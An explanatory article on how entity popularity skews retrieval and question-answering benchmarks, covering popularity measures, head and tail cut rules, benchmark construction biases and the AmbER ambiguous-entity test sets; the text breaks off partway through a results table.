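# Head and tail entities: how popularity skew affects retrieval and question-answering benchmarks

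## Entities, knowledge bases and how popularity is measured

An entity is a particular named thing, such as a person, place, film or company. Much of factual question answering means finding facts about entities, and some entities attract far more attention than others. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer than 5,000 of the 7.5 million titles on the film site IMDb had collected two-thirds of all the votes. Researchers call the most popular entities the head, the least popular the tail, and those in between the torso. The terms describe the curve of popularity plotted against rank, which has a tall spike at the left and then a long, low tail. Most questions in the common test sets are about head entities, so a system can earn a good overall score and still fail on the great majority of entities.

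A knowledge base is a collection of facts or articles in which each entity has its own record. In Wikipedia, for example, each record is an article. Wikidata, a sister project that volunteers have edited since 2012, stores facts in a machine-readable form. It gives every entity an identifier because entities can share a name. Q517 is Napoleon the emperor, and Q3335909 is a rugby player named Napoleon. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Wikidata contained about 1.65 billion such statements in early 2025.

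Triples make it easy to write test questions. A researcher puts the subject of a triple into a template such as "Where was [E] born?" and uses the object as the answer. If the knowledge base lists several objects for the same subject and relation, any of them counts as correct. The questions are rather stiff, but the subject keeps its identifier, so researchers can look up how popular it is, sort the questions by popularity and see where a system starts to fail. With questions that people have typed into a search engine, someone must first work out which entity each one is about.

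### Answering with and without a search

In open-domain question answering, a system must answer a question without being given the document that contains the answer. The usual system has two stages. A retriever searches a large collection, such as English Wikipedia split into about 21 million passages, and returns the few that look most relevant. A reader, now usually a language model, then produces an answer from those passages. If the retriever returns an article about the wrong Napoleon, even a good reader lacks the information it needs, and a reader can also misread the right article.

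Researchers use two measurements to separate retrieval errors from reader errors. Top-k retrieval accuracy is the share of questions for which a correct document or passage is among the first k results, so a correct passage ranked nineteenth still counts as a success for top-20 accuracy. In the oracle setting, researchers give the reader the correct document, so any remaining errors come from the reader.

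A closed-book system has no retriever. The language model answers from facts stored in its parameters during training, which is usually called recall. Closed-book and retrieval-based systems can both show popularity bias, a tendency to do better on popular entities or to return them when the question is about a less popular one, but the causes differ. Recall depends on what the training text contained about the entity. A retriever has access to the entity's article, however obscure the entity, and only needs to find it, so the matching method is important.

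A sparse retriever matches words. It represents a text as a list of weights, one for each word in the vocabulary, and is called "sparse" because nearly all of them are zero. In TF-IDF, the classic scheme, a word's weight in a passage is the number of times it occurs there multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) includes the question "Where was Arve Furset born?" In a collection of 21 million passages, using base-10 logarithms, a word found in 2.1 million passages gets a factor of 1. If "Furset" occurs in only 21, its factor is 6. The rare surname therefore dominates the score, and passages that contain it rank at the top even if nobody has asked about Arve Furset before. BM25, the scheme most systems now use, is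 based on the same idea but also damps the effect of repeated words and corrects for passage length. Neither scheme needs training on questions. However, because both match words rather than meanings, a passage that calls someone "a native of Oslo" gets no credit for answering a question that uses the word "born".

A dense retriever compares learned numerical representations of questions and passages. One neural network, the question encoder, turns the question into a list of several hundred numbers. A second, the passage encoder, does the same for every passage in advance. The retriever returns the passages whose lists have the largest inner product with the question's. In DPR (dense passage retriever), both encoders start as copies of BERT, a 2018 language model. Training on questions with known passages then raises the inner product for the right passage and lowers it for wrong ones, which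 include passages belonging to other questions and decoys that BM25 ranks highly. Contriever, another dense retriever, learns first from large amounts of unlabelled text and then from search questions. Dense retrievers can match "born" with "a native of", but the few hundred numbers must encode whom a passage is about as well as what it says. The encoder learns to do this from the names in its training data, so it may not give an unfamiliar surname a representation distinct from those of similar surnames.

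### The overall score as a weighted average

Test sets usually report one number, the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. Split the questions by popularity and that number turns out to be a weighted average:

overall score = sum over groups of (share of questions in the group × accuracy in the group)

The accuracies belong to the system. The shares, which make up the test mix, belong to whoever assembled the questions.

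Suppose, ignoring torso entities for simplicity, that system A correctly answers 80% of questions about head entities and 30% of questions about tail entities, while system B correctly answers 72% and 68%. On a test with 90% head questions, A scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75.0 and B scores 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 68 = 71.6, so A looks better. On a test split evenly between head and tail questions, B scores 70 and A scores 55.

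With a head share of h, A's lead is 8h − 38(1 − h) points, or 46h − 38. The two systems tie at h = 38/46, about 82.6%. In general, two such systems tie when the head share equals the second system's advantage on the tail divided by the sum of that advantage and the first system's advantage on the head. The head share at the tie is high here because A's advantage on the head is small and its deficit on the tail is large. A buyer who looked only at a test set with 90% head questions would choose A, but the other system would score higher if a fifth or more of the real questions concerned the tail.

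These calculations require first classifying entities as head or tail. That takes a measure of popularity and a rule for dividing the ranking, and researchers have used several of each.

### Measures of popularity

The most common measure is page views, the number of times people open an entity's Wikipedia article in a given period. Page views record public attention directly, and a program can fetch them for free. Alex Mallen and colleagues used them in PopQA, the question set they built for *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), as a stand-in for how often the web discusses an entity. They did so because counting mentions in training text requires massive computation or gives noisy results, and because the makers of models such as GPT-3 had not released their training text.

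Page views depend heavily on when they are counted. Pössel (2026), in *English-speaking Wikipedia users' interest in astronomy*, found clear peaks over ten years in views of articles connected with astronomical news. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* shows a similar spike on 8 May 2025, when the Vatican announced the election of Pope Leo XIV. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, nevertheless ranked entities by views in a single month, October 2019. Because views fluctuate, they discarded cases in which the top two entities had similar view counts. A longer window smooths out the spikes, but it favours entities that have been around throughout, and it can extend past a model's training cutoff. Greenland, for example, drew far more interest after 2024 than a model trained on text up to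 that year could reflect.

Page views also depend on the language edition. The English edition gets about 49% of Wikipedia views, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Mandarin Chinese and Hindi are the most spoken languages after English, but the Chinese edition ranks eighth by views and the Hindi edition 25th. China has blocked Wikipedia on the mainland since 2019. A singer known to half of India can therefore be a tail entity when popularity is measured by English page views.

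Bots account for 35% of Wikipedia's page views, by the Wikimedia Foundation's figures. Human readers concentrate on popular pages, whereas crawlers open everything. The foundation labels the bots it recognises, and careful researchers exclude them, but some bots pose as people. In May 2025 a surge of apparent readers from Brazil turned out to be bots, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Once the foundation had corrected its detection method, it found that human traffic was down by about 8%. Undetected bots distort view counts most in the tail. A disguised crawler that opens every article once a week adds 52 views a year to each, which doubles the count of an article with 52 views but barely changes the count of one with a million.

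Page views can misstate popularity, even for head entities. Pew Research Center left Cleopatra out of its list of popular articles because Google's voice assistant had used her as an example query, which inflated her count. It also dropped any page with less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, a sign of automated traffic. Redirects cause a smaller undercount, because under the Wikimedia Foundation's counting rules, a view that arrives through a redirect from an alternative spelling does not count towards the article. This presumably most affects entities with many spellings, such as people whose names come from another script.

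Incoming links offer a steadier measure. Sciavolino and colleagues counted the Wikipedia hyperlinks that lead to an entity's article, reasoning that editors link to what they write about. News affects this count slowly, and bots that only read pages do not affect it. Because Wikipedia's style guide asks editors to link only the first mention in an article, the count is closer to the number of articles that mention an entity than to the number of mentions. The count is also high for entities that serve as reference points, such as countries and sports leagues, because thousands of articles link to them even though the readers of those articles have no particular interest in them.

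Another measure of popularity is the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata or a similar knowledge base. Sun and colleagues used this measure for DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, because they had no traffic data for it. The count requires no outside data and shows how thoroughly people have documented an entity. It is a weaker measure of public interest, because a bulk import from a catalogue can give an obscure entity dozens of statements. Statement counts also spread popularity more evenly than traffic does. When Sun and colleagues divided each ranking by the same rule, the torso contained 0.05% of IMDb's titles, ranked by votes, but nearly 16% of DBpedia's entities, ranked by facts.

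Votes, ratings and citations are a more specialised kind of traffic. Sun and colleagues counted IMDb votes for films, Goodreads ratings for books and citations for scholarly articles. They ignored whether the votes were favourable, since a notoriously bad film is still well known. These counts come from people who care about the subject, but they can't be compared across fields (500 votes for a film and 500 citations for an article mean very different things), and new entities have had no time to collect any. Sun and colleagues therefore ranked each type of entity separately and left out recent ones. IMDb's users don't vote on people, so each person was given the votes of the titles he or she is known for. This can produce odd results. Debbi Datz-Pyle, whom few people would recognise, ranks in the top tenth of the head because one of her credits is *The Matrix*.

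For a closed-book model, the most relevant measure is how many times its training text mentions the entity, because its knowledge comes from that text. This measure also takes by far the most computing resources to obtain. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all the training text. Building the index took seven days on 16 computers with 380 processor cores each, and about 100 terabytes of storage. Outsiders cannot do the same for most commercial models because they do not have access to the training text.

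Counting an entity's mentions is difficult even when the text is available. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Buffalo", which may be a city, an animal or a football team, and the team may also be called "the Bills" or just "the team". They tested how many of the passages found by searching for a name were really about the entity. When they searched for the main name alone, the share fell to 84% as they included more passages. When they added the aliases listed in Wikidata and ignored capitalization, it fell to 27%. Their method, which uses hyperlinks and two language-processing models to decide what each mention refers to, stayed above 97%. The two models took five days on eight high-end graphics processors to process English Wikipedia, which is much smaller than the training text of a large model. Even a perfect count of an entity's mentions would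 not show how often a particular fact about it appears, and that frequency tracks a model's accuracy more closely.

Some researchers combine several measures of popularity. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how often language models make things up, uses page views, links from other entities, neighbours in the knowledge base, identifiers in outside databases, the length of the Wikipedia article and the number of statements. The combined score is less affected by the quirks of any one count, but it is harder to interpret because two entities can get the same score for different reasons.

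### How far the measures agree

The choice between these measures would hardly matter if they all ranked entities in much the same order. The standard check is Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the same items. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures of popularity over 35,868 entities: the number of facts pointing to an entity, its page views in 2024, and the number of times its name occurred in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Researchers often treat these measures as interchangeable, but the correlations between them were low. Fact counts correlated at 0.235 with page views and 0.308 with name counts, while page views and name counts correlated at 0.351. The United States ranked first on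 both facts and name counts, but ESPN, Dell Technologies and assembly language each had at least 15 facts pointing to them and occurred only once in the sampled text. Part of the disagreement may well come from how the program matched names, since 200,000 Wikipedia articles very likely mention a major American sports network like ESPN more than once.

Mozafari and colleagues found a much higher correlation, averaging 0.755 across five types of entity, between page views and mentions in OLMo's training text. But from 5,000 random entities of each type, they kept only the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. If page views separated those two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random, the correlation would still be about 0.75, because the gap between two equal halves of a ranking accounts for three-quarters of the variance in rank. The 0.755 average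 therefore shows little more than that page views can distinguish popular entities from obscure ones. Within the popular group the correlation was 0.41, and within the obscure group it was 0.10; for obscure people and places it was practically zero. Any correlation shrinks over a narrower range of data, but 0.10 is still very weak. Page views are good enough to identify tail entities but nearly useless for ranking them against each other.

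Mozafari and colleagues also had OLMo pick the more popular entity in each of many pairs, then turned its choices into a ranking. With the larger of two models, this ranking correlated with popularity in the training text at 0.795 overall and 0.31 among obscure entities, better than page views in both cases. It might be a useful substitute when the training text isn't public, although a measure taken from one model is a doubtful basis for comparing several.

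Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, made the broadest check of page views, with 22 open models released between 2023 and 2025. They could not count mentions in the training text of so many models, so they measured each model's familiarity with an entity's name. A language model assigns a probability to every token given the tokens before it. Familiarity is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities over the L tokens of the name, with no question or other context around it:

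familiarity = (1/L) × sum over the tokens of log P(token | earlier tokens)

A name that appeared often in a model's training data should be less surprising to the model. Abdallah and colleagues report a mean Spearman correlation of 0.70 between familiarity and page views, though the 22 values they list average nearer 0.67. The correlation rose with model size, and ranged from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.85 for the largest (32 billion).

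This is decent evidence that page views reflect something that models of different origins have in common, as a measure for comparing them should. The evidence has two weaknesses. Familiarity is tied to a name rather than an entity, so the rugby player Napoleon is rated as more familiar because of the emperor. Abdallah and colleagues also give a single coefficient per model for the whole range of popularity. In the OLMo study, that kind of figure looked reassuring until one examined the tail separately.

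### Where the head ends and the tail begins

Popularity rankings have no natural breaks, so researchers have to choose where to divide them. Sun and colleagues sort entities by popularity and add up the scores from the top. The head ends where the running total reaches a third of the whole, and the torso ends where it reaches two-thirds. Sciavolino and colleagues use a finer version with eight groups, each with about the same total number of links. This method works with any measure of popularity and gives each group an equal share of public attention, but it produces an enormous tail. For IMDb titles, the head has 767 entries and the torso 4,113, so the 5,000th most voted-on title out of 7.5 million counts as tail, even though plenty of people will have seen it.

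A fixed threshold is simpler. Mallen and colleagues report some of their results separately for entities above 10,000 monthly page views. This threshold means the same thing in every test set that uses the same measure and period, though it needs adjusting whenever Wikipedia's overall traffic shifts. Abdallah and colleagues also use fixed thresholds, at 0.3 and 0.7, but they rescale popularity within each multiple-choice question so that the most popular option scores 1. In one question that includes Marguerite of Valois as an option, Marie de' Medici scores 0.356, which puts her in the middle group. A sufficiently famous alternative option would have lowered her score below 0.3 and put her in the unpopular group.

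A third approach uses percentiles, taking a fixed share of the ranking from either end. The OLMo study uses the top and bottom 4% of the entities sampled for each type, and Mallen and colleagues single out the 4,000 least popular of their roughly 14,000 questions. This lets researchers choose a convenient group size, but how popular the entities in each group are depends on the collection. In a test set full of celebrities, even the bottom quarter consists of people with some fame.

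Chen and colleagues define head and tail entities separately for each name. Among the entities that share a name, the one with the most page views is the head and the rest are tail. They discard the name if the top entity leads the second by less than 10%. This definition suits a test of whether a retriever can tell namesakes apart. However, an entity can be tail without being obscure if it shares its name with something more famous, and a barely known entity can be the head of its group.

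A toy knowledge base shows how much the rule can matter. It has 25 entities: one with 1,000 page views, four with 250 each and twenty with 50 each. Each tier has 1,000 views in total, so dividing the views into thirds gives groups of 1, 4 and 20 entities. A system answers ten questions about each entity and gets nine right for the most popular one, six for each of the four in the middle tier and two for each of the other twenty. For the last rule, suppose that three entities, one from each tier, share a name.

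| Rule | Entities in head | Entities in tail | Head accuracy | Tail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds of total views | 1 | 20 | 90% | 20% |
| Fixed threshold at 500 views | 1 | 24 | 90% | 27% |
| Top and bottom 8 of the ranking | 8 | 8 | 49% | 20% |
| Within one shared name | 1 | 2 | 90% | 40% |

The system's answers are the same in every row. The percentile rule halves its head accuracy because it has to fill up the head with three entities that have 50 views each, chosen arbitrarily from twenty that are tied. The shared-name rule doubles its tail accuracy because half of that tail is an entity with 250 views.

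The choice of cut also affects the overall score when a benchmark sets the number of questions for each group. If it draws entities at random, 80% of the questions will concern the twenty least popular, and the overall score will be 29%. Sun and colleagues instead ask equal numbers of questions about head, torso and tail entities. With the groups cut at thirds of total views, the same system scores 57% on that mix.

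## Why test sets are mostly about famous entities

People who build test sets seldom choose the mix of famous and obscure entities. The mix depends on which news stories, search queries or quiz questions they collect and which they discard as unusable. Researchers have studied the resulting mix most closely in entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right record in a knowledge base, because those test sets label each name with the correct entity's identifier.

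### Entity linking

In *Evaluating Entity Linking* (2016), van Erp, Mendes and colleagues examined seven test sets. The best known, AIDA CoNLL-YAGO, consists of Reuters news stories from August 1996 to August 1997. The others contain tweets, later news, sentences from Wikipedia and posts from a blog about the history of science. Within each set, a name referred to an average of between 1.02 and 1.11 different entities. They also measured dominance, roughly the share of a name's occurrences that refer to its most common meaning. If "Berlin" occurs 100 times and means the German capital in 80 of them, its dominance is 0.8. Average dominance in the seven sets was between 0.97 and 0.99. A program that ignores the rest of the sentence and always picks the most popular entity with the right name can therefore do well on them.

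Ilievski, Postma and Vossen (2016), in *Semantic overfitting*, found similar results in the part of AIDA that researchers usually test on, with 1.09 meanings per name and a dominance of 0.98. This is partly because the sets are small. Most names in them are rare, and a name that occurs only once has one meaning and a dominance of 1 by definition. Names are far more ambiguous outside the test sets. For example, Wikipedia lists more than 30 possible meanings for "Naumann".

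Van Erp and colleagues measured popularity with PageRank, which scores an entity by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from high-scoring entities. Goethe's *Faust* has few links, but one of them comes from Goethe, so it still scores well. Entities in all seven test sets had much higher PageRank than DBpedia entities in general. The sets also shared some entities. Wikinews covers Airbus, Apple, General Motors and the stock market in articles from 2004 to 2011, yet 65 of its 279 entities also occur in AIDA's stories from the 1990s. Every set did include some tail entities with the lowest possible PageRank.

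Ilievski, Vossen and Schlobach (2018), in *Systematic Study of Long Tail Phenomena in Entity Linking*, combined AIDA with two smaller news collections and found that 93% of the names had a single meaning. They also report that most mentions refer to entities with low PageRank. This finding and the 2016 result can both be true because PageRank is so skewed that an entity can be far above the typical DBpedia entry and still be far below the United States, which is mentioned as "U.S." 462 times in these texts. They then ran three entity linkers of the time on the combined collection. The linkers' F1 scores (a measure that penalises both wrong and missed links) were 6 to 14 points lower on ambiguous names than overall, but there were so few ambiguous names that this weakness was not visible in the overall scores.

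Fame also changes over time. For two of the test sets, Ilievski and colleagues ranked entities that shared a name by their page views in the month each document appeared. The correct entity had an average rank of 1.51 in one set and 1.92 in the other, and received just over half of the views for all entities with that name. They interpret this as a bias towards entities that were popular when the set was made. The bias looks real but moderate, since an average rank of nearly 2 means that the most viewed entity was often the wrong one.

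Old documents make a useful comparison because different people were famous when they were written. In *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking*, Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) built a test set called MHERCL from British music periodicals published between 1823 and 1900. They measured popularity by counting links within Wikipedia. Entities in MHERCL mostly have between 10 and 1,000 links, while those in AIDA cluster at higher values. But historical test sets can also contain popular entities. HIPE-2020, for example, has one cluster of entities at around 100 links and another above 10,000.

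*KE-MHISTO* (Graciotti, Piano and colleagues, 2025) extended MHERCL with Italian periodicals and repeated the comparison using page views across Wikipedia and its sister projects. AIDA again consisted mainly of very popular entities. The results also show that popularity only partly determines how hard a test is. WNED-WIKI, a set made from Wikipedia text, has a similar popularity distribution to the English periodicals. But at the tenth percentile of popularity, Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from late 2024, scored 0.70 on WNED-WIKI and 0 on the periodicals. The periodicals contain outdated names and scanning errors, and the model had probably seen text much like WNED-WIKI's in training.

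### Question answering

Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, consists of questions that people typed into its search engine. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, by Mallen and colleagues, found that popular entities dominate its development set. They identified entities with a linker called TagMe, kept links that scored at least 0.22, and measured popularity by page views. If a question mentioned several entities, they used the least popular one, which makes the dataset look as obscure as possible. EntityQuestions, which Sciavolino and colleagues generated from Wikidata triples, had few popular entities by the same measure.

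TagMe may have erred in the opposite direction. If it missed an obscure name, or matched it to a famous namesake, the question would seem to be about a more popular entity than it was. The comparison in KE-MHISTO avoids this problem by using the Wikipedia page each answer comes from. Like the TagMe analysis, it shows that highly popular entities dominate Natural Questions. They also dominate SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, is less skewed.

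TriviaQA takes its questions from trivia websites. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how common the facts behind these questions are in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection that EleutherAI used to train its GPT-Neo models. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Their histogram shows that many TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 such documents.

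These counts are somewhat too high. Many documents mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there, and when a question contained several entities, Kandpal and colleagues used the one that appeared most often with the answer. They also discarded questions in which their linker found no entity, and questions with a count of zero, which they attributed to linking errors. Some of the questions with a count of zero may have been about facts that were missing from the text. The histogram leaves these out, so it provides little information about the rarest facts in TriviaQA.

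A more recent comparison is of the popularity of answers rather than of the entities the questions are about. Abdallah and colleagues drew their multiple-choice questions from four sets. The table gives the popularity of the correct answers on their scale, where the most popular option scores 1. MuSiQue's questions take several steps to answer, and WebQuestions is an older set of short factual questions.

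| Test set | Questions kept | Median popularity of correct answer | Below 0.1 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 9,584 | 0.087 | 52.9% | 6.8% |
| MuSiQue | 874 | 0.102 | 49.8% | 4.2% |
| WebQuestions | 702 | 0.160 | 38.6% | 10.3% |
| Natural Questions | 1,050 | 0.170 | 37.7% | 10.0% |

The median for Natural Questions is about twice that for EntityQuestions, which fits the other evidence. The absolute values are less informative because Abdallah and colleagues kept a question only if they had at least three wrong answers more popular than the correct one. That rule excludes many questions with answers such as the United States, so all four sets look more obscure than they are. An answer's popularity can also differ greatly from that of the question's subject. "In what country is [E]?" has a famous answer even when E is a little-known village.

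### How famous entities come to dominate

Search logs favour famous entities even before anyone selects questions from them. A log is a sample of requests rather than entities, so an entity that people ask about 10,000 times as often is 10,000 times as likely to turn up. Natural Questions strengthened this effect by starting from queries that several users had typed within a short period, then keeping those for which Google returned a Wikipedia page among its first five results. A question that only one user asked during that period, about a person with no Wikipedia article, could not be included.

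Quiz writers have reason to prefer famous subjects, since a question no player can answer is not much fun. In *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023) note that TriviaQA's questions are generally about popular entities or facts. They add that the cost of writing questions by hand limits the number and variety of test sets.

News stories are selective in a similar way, because reporters write repeatedly about people and organisations that readers already follow. But reporters choose subjects for their news value at the time, and those subjects may not stay famous. The 2018 entity-linking study gives the example of Predrag Mijatović, a footballer whom AIDA's stories mention often but whose PageRank is low. In the combined collection, the correlation between an entity's PageRank and its number of mentions was only 0.33. A test set made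 from old news therefore contains some entities that were famous then and are tail entities now.

Next, the person writing the question must be able to find an answer. For KE-MHISTO, students read the old periodicals, matched each name to a Wikidata record where they could, found its Wikipedia article, picked a passage and wrote a question about it. This is a sensible way to ensure that each question has a verifiable answer, but it restricts the questions to people and works that have a Wikipedia article with something worth asking about, even though the project was designed to reach obscure entities.

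Many entities have no Wikipedia article. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) describes a test set about rivers, natural disasters and car models. Wikidata has records for more than 400,000 rivers, but fewer than 10% of them link to a Wikipedia page. The test set also leaves out stubs and pages shorter than 200 characters, because they have too little text to check a model's answers against. The paper acknowledges that this slightly skewed the set toward popular entities. Requiring a page at all probably had a much larger effect, since it excluded more than nine in ten rivers.

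Requiring detailed records also skews test sets toward famous entities in Wikidata, where most entities have little information. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested language models on a random sample of entities, of which 62% had fewer than 20 statements and only about 5% had 50 or more. Question writers who want a choice of facts will tend to pick from that 5%.

Test sets also lose entities because of shared names. When Kumar and colleagues generated questions automatically, they found that "Who was cast in Jesus?" has no single right answer, because Wikidata has entries for at least two films called *Jesus*. RiDiC reports that more entities share a name as popularity falls. A rule that each question must have one clear answer therefore removes proportionally more tail entities, unless the writer adds a detail to distinguish entities with the same name.

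Finally, researchers often discard items whose entity has no record at all. In MHERCL, 30% of the mentions have no matching entry in Wikidata. The test set includes these mentions, but the popularity comparison had to leave them out, so the gap between MHERCL and AIDA is probably wider than the plot shows. The problem extends beyond nineteenth-century texts. An earlier study that the 2018 paper cites found no Wikipedia entry for about half the people mentioned in news articles. In the English periodicals, 55% of the women had no Wikidata record, compared with 27% of the men. A test set that drops people without records will therefore contain fewer women as well as fewer obscure people.

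Mild filters, each with a good reason behind it, can together shrink the tail's share of a test set even when nobody intends to favour famous entities. Suppose that 30% of the candidate questions concern tail entities. The first filter keeps questions with a findable answer, which are 95% of the head questions and 50% of the tail questions. The second keeps questions whose entity has an unambiguous name, which are 95% of the remaining head questions and 70% of the remaining tail questions. Together, the filters keep about 90% of the head questions and 35% of the tail questions, so the tail's share falls from 30% to 14%.

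### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

Some test makers select for difficulty instead, which tends to shift the mix toward less famous entities. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. Its question writers looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person then had to reach the writer's answer independently.

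A simple model shows how strongly this can favour the tail. Suppose that 80% of the draft questions concern head entities, which each model answers correctly 90% of the time, and 20% concern tail entities, which each answers correctly 30% of the time. If the models make their errors independently, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is

head: 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

tail: 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99%

The tail's share of the questions then rises from 20% to 42%. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the effect stronger. In the extreme case where all four fail on the same questions, 10% of head questions and 70% of tail questions remain, and the tail's share is 64%.

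SimpleQA is not necessarily mostly about obscure entities. A model can also fail on a minor detail about someone famous, such as the date on which a president received an honorary degree, and the second person's check still favours questions whose answers are easy to find. In 2025 researchers at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a subset of 1,000 questions, after removing duplicates, correcting answers and balancing the topics. Both sets classify questions by topic and type of answer, but neither includes data on how popular the entities are, so low scores on them are not evidence of weakness on the tail. To measure popularity, someone would have to link each question to its entity and look up the page views, as Mallen and colleagues did for Natural Questions.

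### Whether a test should match what people ask

The usual defence of a head-heavy test is that people do ask about famous things. A company that wants to know how often its assistant will satisfy users should weight each kind of question by how often they ask it. On this view, a test with equal numbers of head and tail questions would be misleading, because it would treat a failure that affects one user in a thousand as seriously as one that affects half of them. Ilievski and colleagues consider a similar argument, that test sets for word meanings might correctly represent the language of their period and genre. They reply that such sets still do not test whether a system can cope when the situation changes.

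Most existing test sets do not reproduce what people ask, so the argument that an average score should reflect real demand, though correct, is a weaker defence of them. Natural Questions leaves out queries that only one person typed, which are the ones most likely to be about tail entities. The tail can also be large in total even though each entity in it attracts little interest. On IMDb, titles outside the top 4,880 receive a third of all votes, so a test that matched public attention, as measured by votes, would devote a third of its questions to them.

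Even a test that perfectly represents users' questions measures average accuracy, which can be high when accuracy on less popular entities is low. If 5% of the questions concern the tail, a drop in accuracy on them from 60% to 20% lowers overall accuracy by only two points. Scoring the tail questions separately helps only if there are enough of them. A test of 1,000 questions would include 50, and if a system got half of them right, the 95% margin of error on that score would be about 14 points either way. The average also applies only to users who ask the same mix of questions. A local historian or a company searching its list of suppliers may ask almost entirely about the tail.

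The difference still matters for recent models. *Beyond Questions* divided its random entities into three groups by their number of Wikidata statements and measured recall, the share of the reference facts that a model produced. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 24% for entities with fewer than 20 statements, 29% for those with 20 to 49 and 39% for those with 50 or more. Weighting the groups by their actual shares of 62%, 33% and 5% gives an average of 26%. If the shares of the first and last groups were swapped, as they might be in a set made from search queries, the average would be 35%.

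## AmbER sets: telling apart entities that share a name

Makers of test sets often discard questions about entities that share a name, and lose many tail entities that way. In 2021 Chen and colleagues built the AmbER sets entirely from such entities. One example is the name Abe Lincoln, which belongs to both the US president and a trombonist. A retriever that always returned the best-known Abe Lincoln, ignoring the rest of the question, would still find the right article for "Which battle did Abe Lincoln fight in?" Checking whether a retriever uses the rest of the question requires a second question about the trombonist, such as "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" For that question BLINK, a retriever from 2020, ranked the president first, his assassin John Wilkes Booth second and the trombonist sixth.

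The shortcut is hard to detect because it usually works. In *TABi*, Leszczynski, Fu and colleagues (2022) found that 93% of mentions of George Washington in a sample of Wikipedia referred to the president rather than to others with the name, such as the baseball player. In *CADEL* (2026), a collection of Japanese administrative web pages, two rules that picked the most popular Wikidata record with a matching name were right for 69.3% and 75.5% of the names that had an exact counterpart in Wikidata.

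When someone types only a name, the shortcut of favouring the famous entity is the right behaviour. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026), which describes the location search in a people-finding service, requires the dominant meaning of "Alexandria" to come before the less likely ones. The shortcut becomes an error when the question contains a detail that rules out the famous entity, such as a mention of a trombone.

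The questions in an AmbER set (short for Ambiguous Entity Retrieval) all use the same name. They cover the head, here the most popular entity with that name, and at least one tail entity. Each question must also contain enough information to identify its subject. "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" would not qualify because it fits both men. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) later used the same groups of entities to write questions that leave the subject open, to test whether systems detect the ambiguity.

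### Building the sets

Chen and colleagues automated nearly all of the work. Wikidata lists each entity's aliases (all the names it goes by), and their program collected the aliases shared by several entities and sorted them into two collections. One contains only people. The other contains works, companies, cities and bands, and entities that share a name are of different types, such as Apple the company and Apple the band. The program dropped any set in which the head's lead in page views for October 2019 was below 10%.

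The program then looked for facts that could distinguish the entities. It kept only properties that a single entity in the set had, drawn from a fixed list that included instrument, sport and military branch for people. If Wikidata listed an instrument for both Lincolns, neither would get a question about instruments. The program also matched each entity to its article in a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia and discarded any fact whose answer did not appear in the article's first 350 tokens. This last filter cut the facts about people from 17,079 to 5,942 and the other facts from 22,219 to 13,804.

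Three of the researchers each wrote a question template for every property, such as "Which musical instrument did [name] play?" Each fact produced four queries: one question, one slot-filling query (the name followed by the name of the property), and two claims for fact checking, one true and one false. To make the false claim, the program replaced the correct value with the most common other value in Wikidata, claiming, for example, that the trombonist played the piano. There are 2,093 sets about people and 5,237 about other entities, with a total of 78,984 queries, of which 19,746 are questions. The average set has between two and three entities, but only about two have a usable fact, so a typical set pairs one head entity with one tail entity.

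### Accuracy on head and tail

Chen and colleagues tested TF-IDF, DPR and two entity linkers from 2020, BLINK and Bootleg, as retrievers. BLINK compares a learned representation of the name in its context with a learned representation of each entity's description. Bootleg takes its candidates from a list of the entities that go by each name, and uses their types and relations in a knowledge base to choose among them. The table shows retrieval accuracy on the questions, in percent.

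| Collection | Retriever | Top-1, head | Top-1, tail | Sets all correct | Top-20, head | Top-20, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 82.0 | 64.8 |
| People | DPR | 19.6 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 49.3 | 25.3 |
| People | BLINK | 40.5 | 24.6 | 6.6 | 60.3 | 57.5 |
| People | Bootleg | 77.1 | 59.1 | 36.1 | 97.6 | 95.6 |
| Other entities | TF-IDF | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 59.1 | 44.4 |
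| Other entities | DPR | 49.2 | 22.2 | 9.3 | 77.9 | 47.8 |
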